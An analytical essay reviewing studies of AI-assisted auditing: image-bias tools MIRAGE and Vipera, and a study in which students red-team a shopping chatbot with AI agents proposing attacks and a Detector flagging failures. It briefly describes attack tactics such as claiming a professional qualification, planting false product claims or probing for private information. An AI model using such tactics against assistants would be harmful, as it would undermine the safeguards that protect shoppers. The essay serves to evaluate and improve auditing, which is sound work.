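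The study was a pilot with no control group. Everyone saw pictures from one model and then from four, so they also got a second look and four times as many pictures. Thirty-two pictures from a single model might have worked just as well. The team left controlled experiments for future work. There is also no separate replication. Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025) had already described the intern and the dinner party in *MIRAGE*, after a study with five people, but those five appear to be among the later fifteen.

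### Charts and suggestions for larger sets of pictures

MIRAGE gives people more images to compare, but they still have to review them themselves. For *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed five experienced auditors, who typically reviewed about ten images at a time. One had generated about 300 images, covering ten occupations, and used an AI tool to record the demographics.

Vipera builds this kind of counting into the auditing tool. When a user generates, say, 15 pictures of a doctor, a language model lists what is in a few of them and arranges the items in a tree, with "doctor" under "foreground". The user can add "gender" under "doctor" as a criterion. A second language model then labels every picture, and a bar chart shows how many of the doctors are men.

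Vipera can also suggest a criterion based on a difference between two pictures, such as whether the doctor has a stethoscope. It can suggest a new prompt too, such as replacing "doctor" with "nurse". If the user accepts, Vipera applies the existing criteria to the pictures of nurses so that the user can compare the charts.

Twenty students and four expert auditors tested Stable Diffusion XL using different versions of the tool. The plain version had only criteria and charts. A second version added the tree, a third added the suggestions instead, and the full version had both. Everyone used the plain version first and the full version last. In between, half used the tree version and half used the suggestions version. Each session lasted 15 minutes.

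Participants rated their own performance higher with the full version than with the plain one. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the published figures match a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.08, so I would treat the gain as weak evidence even before considering the order.

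The order matters because participants stayed on the same topic throughout. By the last session they had practiced, which could make them feel more capable, and had already found the most obvious problems. Huang and colleagues fixed the order because people who had already used the full version might judge the plain one by its missing features. That concern is reasonable, but the design can't separate the effect of the full version from the effect of coming last.

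Participants saved less evidence with the full version than with the plain one. They could bookmark a picture or chart for their report, and Huang and colleagues used bookmarks as a rough count of insights. Participants made 1.2 bookmarks per prompt in the plain version and 0.8 in the full one. The rate fell partly because people tried more prompts when they had suggestions, but the total number of bookmarks fell too. Huang and colleagues think participants spent more time exploring and less time documenting.

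The middle sessions allow a fairer comparison, because both groups had used only the plain version before. Participants made 1.2 bookmarks per prompt with the tree and 0.9 with the suggestions. They reported much less mental effort with the suggestions than with the plain version, but no such drop with the tree. So practice and boredom probably don't explain all the differences, although each group had only 12 people.

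AI wrote 87.2% of the criteria in the suggestions version and 78.4% in the full version. Its share of the prompts was lower, at 61.8% and 50.8%. Participants could ignore the suggestions, so they used so many partly because they found them useful. But one reason to ask many users is that they think of different things. If they all take most of their criteria from the same language model, a hundred auditors may find little more than ten would. Some participants said that the suggestions became repetitive.

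One expert relied heavily on looking at the pictures. He said that if he had started with the AI versions, he would probably have followed their guidance, "since I am a lazy person", and missed what he found by looking.

The charts can also be wrong. Many participants noticed mistakes in the AI's labels, but only about half of those participants tried to correct the mistakes, and many trusted the wrong results. One of the auditors interviewed earlier had put the accuracy of such tools at about 90%. At that rate, if a model drew 100 engineers and all of them were men, the chart could show ten women. A user checking whether the model ever draws female engineers would wrongly conclude that it does.

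Vipera's first tree may miss rare things as well. The early prototype analysed every picture, and all five auditors liked how it revealed uncommon objects. The finished version samples four pictures to save time. If something appears in one picture in ten, a sample of four will miss it about 66% of the time. Users can add a missing item to the tree themselves, but only if they think of it.

### Dividing an audit between people and agents

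In Vipera, AI mostly helps people explore and count. Park and colleagues' Human-Agent Audit Collaboration also has AI agents help judge and report failures. The paper came out in September 2026 and has three co-authors at eBay. The study tested a conversational shopping assistant, whereas the Block Center had earlier described a collaboration with eBay on AI-generated product descriptions.

Shopping is a sensible choice because bad advice can cost people money or hurt them. Park and colleagues cite mushroom-foraging books sold on Amazon that were suspected of being AI-generated. The books recommended identifying species by smell or taste, which experts consider life-threatening.

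The team decided how to divide the work using earlier research and 15 consultations with three industry practitioners.

| Activity | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Proposes test messages | Chooses, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect | Nothing | Reads the replies and decides whether to continue |
| Reflect | Flags possible failures | Confirms or dismisses them |
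| Report | Writes a draft | Edits and submits it |
| Synthesize | Groups finished audits | Nothing |
| Review | Nothing | Decides which findings matter |

AI therefore helps with exploring, reflecting and reporting, but fully automates only the grouping. Inspection is left to the auditor, and the final review to a practitioner.

Park and colleagues tested the system with 71 students from one university course. The students did red-teaming, a form of auditing in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. For instance, a student might claim a professional qualification or include a false statement about a product in a question. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. About half started with AI help and the rest without it, which avoids the main problem with the order in the Vipera study.

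The mean attack success rate, the share of a student's test messages that produced a failure, rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. According to the paper's figures for individual students, only nine found any failure without help, while 32, fewer than half the class, found at least one with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 found nothing either way.

Students also tried about a third more kinds of attack, averaging 3.3 each instead of 2.5. But they sent a quarter more messages, so much of the increase may come from trying more often. As a group, the students had already used every kind of attack without help, so the agents mainly got more of them to try the rarer kinds.

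This may be useful when a company has only a few auditors. The benefit is less clear for a large crowd, and the suggestions could make people's attacks more alike. Twenty-four students said the suggestions helped them consider attacks they might not have thought of, but six said they were drawn into the style of the examples.

### Better attacks or changed judgment?

The success rate is hard to interpret, mainly because students judged for themselves whether an attack had worked. In the assisted condition, they first saw the verdict of an AI agent called the Detector. The rate could have risen because the attacks were better, because the Detector pointed out real failures that students would have missed, or because it led them to label acceptable replies as failures.

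The Detector flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 messages sent with AI help, but only 51 counted as successes. The Detector flagged a message when it classified the conversation as containing a failure. For a message to count as a success, the student had to conclude that the attack worked. Another language model, GPT-5.2, extracted these conclusions from the students' written reflections and final reports.

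So the students didn't adopt the Detector's verdict every time, or the success rate would have been close to 89%. If the students were right, at least four in five of the Detector's flags were false alarms, but if the Detector was right, the students missed most of the failures. Some students did complain that the Detector flagged harmless replies.

However, a little deference to the Detector could explain the whole increase. Without help, 4.4% of all messages succeeded. At that rate, 310 messages would give about 14 successes, 37 fewer than the students recorded. If the Detector changed a student's mind on about one flagged message in seven, that would account for all 37, even if the attacks were no better.

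Even the messages students wrote themselves succeeded more often when AI help was available (12.9%) than when it wasn't (4.4%), which makes this harder to dismiss. Students may have learned tactics from the suggestions, as some of them said, but they also had the Detector's verdict in front of them when judging the results. If learning was the reason, students who had AI help first should also have done better in their unaided session than those who started without help, so comparing the two halves of the class would be a useful check.

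A separate experiment shows how strongly AI suggestions can affect this kind of judgment. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The labels chosen by a majority had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's suggestions when people worked unaided, and an 81–87% overlap when they could see the suggestions. People who saw the suggestions weren't any faster, but they felt more confident.

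The suggestions also changed the conclusions a reader would draw from the data. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, appeared four times in the unaided labels and 19 times in a group that saw GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1 when Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to grade it. The labelers were paid crowdworkers doing a different task, so the numbers don't apply directly to auditing. But the effect was far larger than the one in seven that would explain the students' results.

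On the 275 messages the Detector flagged, the student's failure category matched the Detector's 264 times (96%), but at least 213 of those messages did not count as successes. A student could apparently accept the label "safety" and still conclude that the assistant had behaved safely. Students were editing a draft that covered the failure type, so a match may only mean that they left it unchanged.

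Students also left most of the text alone, submitting 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without edits. The Detector had passed only 35 messages, so at least 115 of the unedited reports must have come from conversations in which it had flagged a failure. That is more than twice the number of successes. The Detector may have flagged a minor slip in conversations where the assistant had refused the main request, or students may have disagreed with the draft in their reflections and not bothered to change it. GPT-5.2 may also have misread some of them. Someone would have to read the reports to find out.

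With AI help, the median report grew from 16 words to 52. Longer reports might fix some of the unclear writing that troubled WeAudit's verifiers. But practitioners wanted to know why a user objected, and an unedited draft gives them a language model's explanation instead. One student said they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about" the assisted reports, probably partly because of the 12-minute limit.

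Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the success rate and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. At a minute per message, one expert could review all 558 messages from both conditions in under ten hours.

### What practitioners wanted from the results

In a second study, Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who work at or with the same e-commerce platform. The practitioners tried the system and explored a dashboard of the students' results, grouped by type of attack, failure and product. One looked first at the most common failures, another at the most severe, and a third at privacy, fairness and policy problems, which her team would escalate no matter how rare they were.

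The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered. Without AI help, only two of the 71 students tried to get the assistant to reveal private information, so finding no privacy failures would have been very weak evidence that the assistant kept such information private. The dashboard shows unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, so practitioners can see some of the searching that WeAudit's reports leave out.

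They also wanted to rerun a successful attack after a fix. To do this, a team needs a record of the whole conversation, why it counted as a failure, and which versions of the assistant and the auditing agents were involved. One rerun may not be enough, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. If an attack works one time in five and the fix does nothing, all five of five reruns will still look fine about a third of the time. Longer conversations are harder to retest. The students had mainly tested single messages, and the team added support for longer attacks only afterwards.

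Finally, the practitioners wanted to evaluate the auditing agents. They asked whether the suggested attacks were up to date and varied enough, and one described the change in her work by saying, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents". Some worried that a model used to audit another model would reproduce its own blind spots. The student study gives some reason for this concern, because the shopping assistant and all the auditing agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. If those models have learned the same false information about a product, the assistant could repeat it to a shopper and the Detector could miss it.
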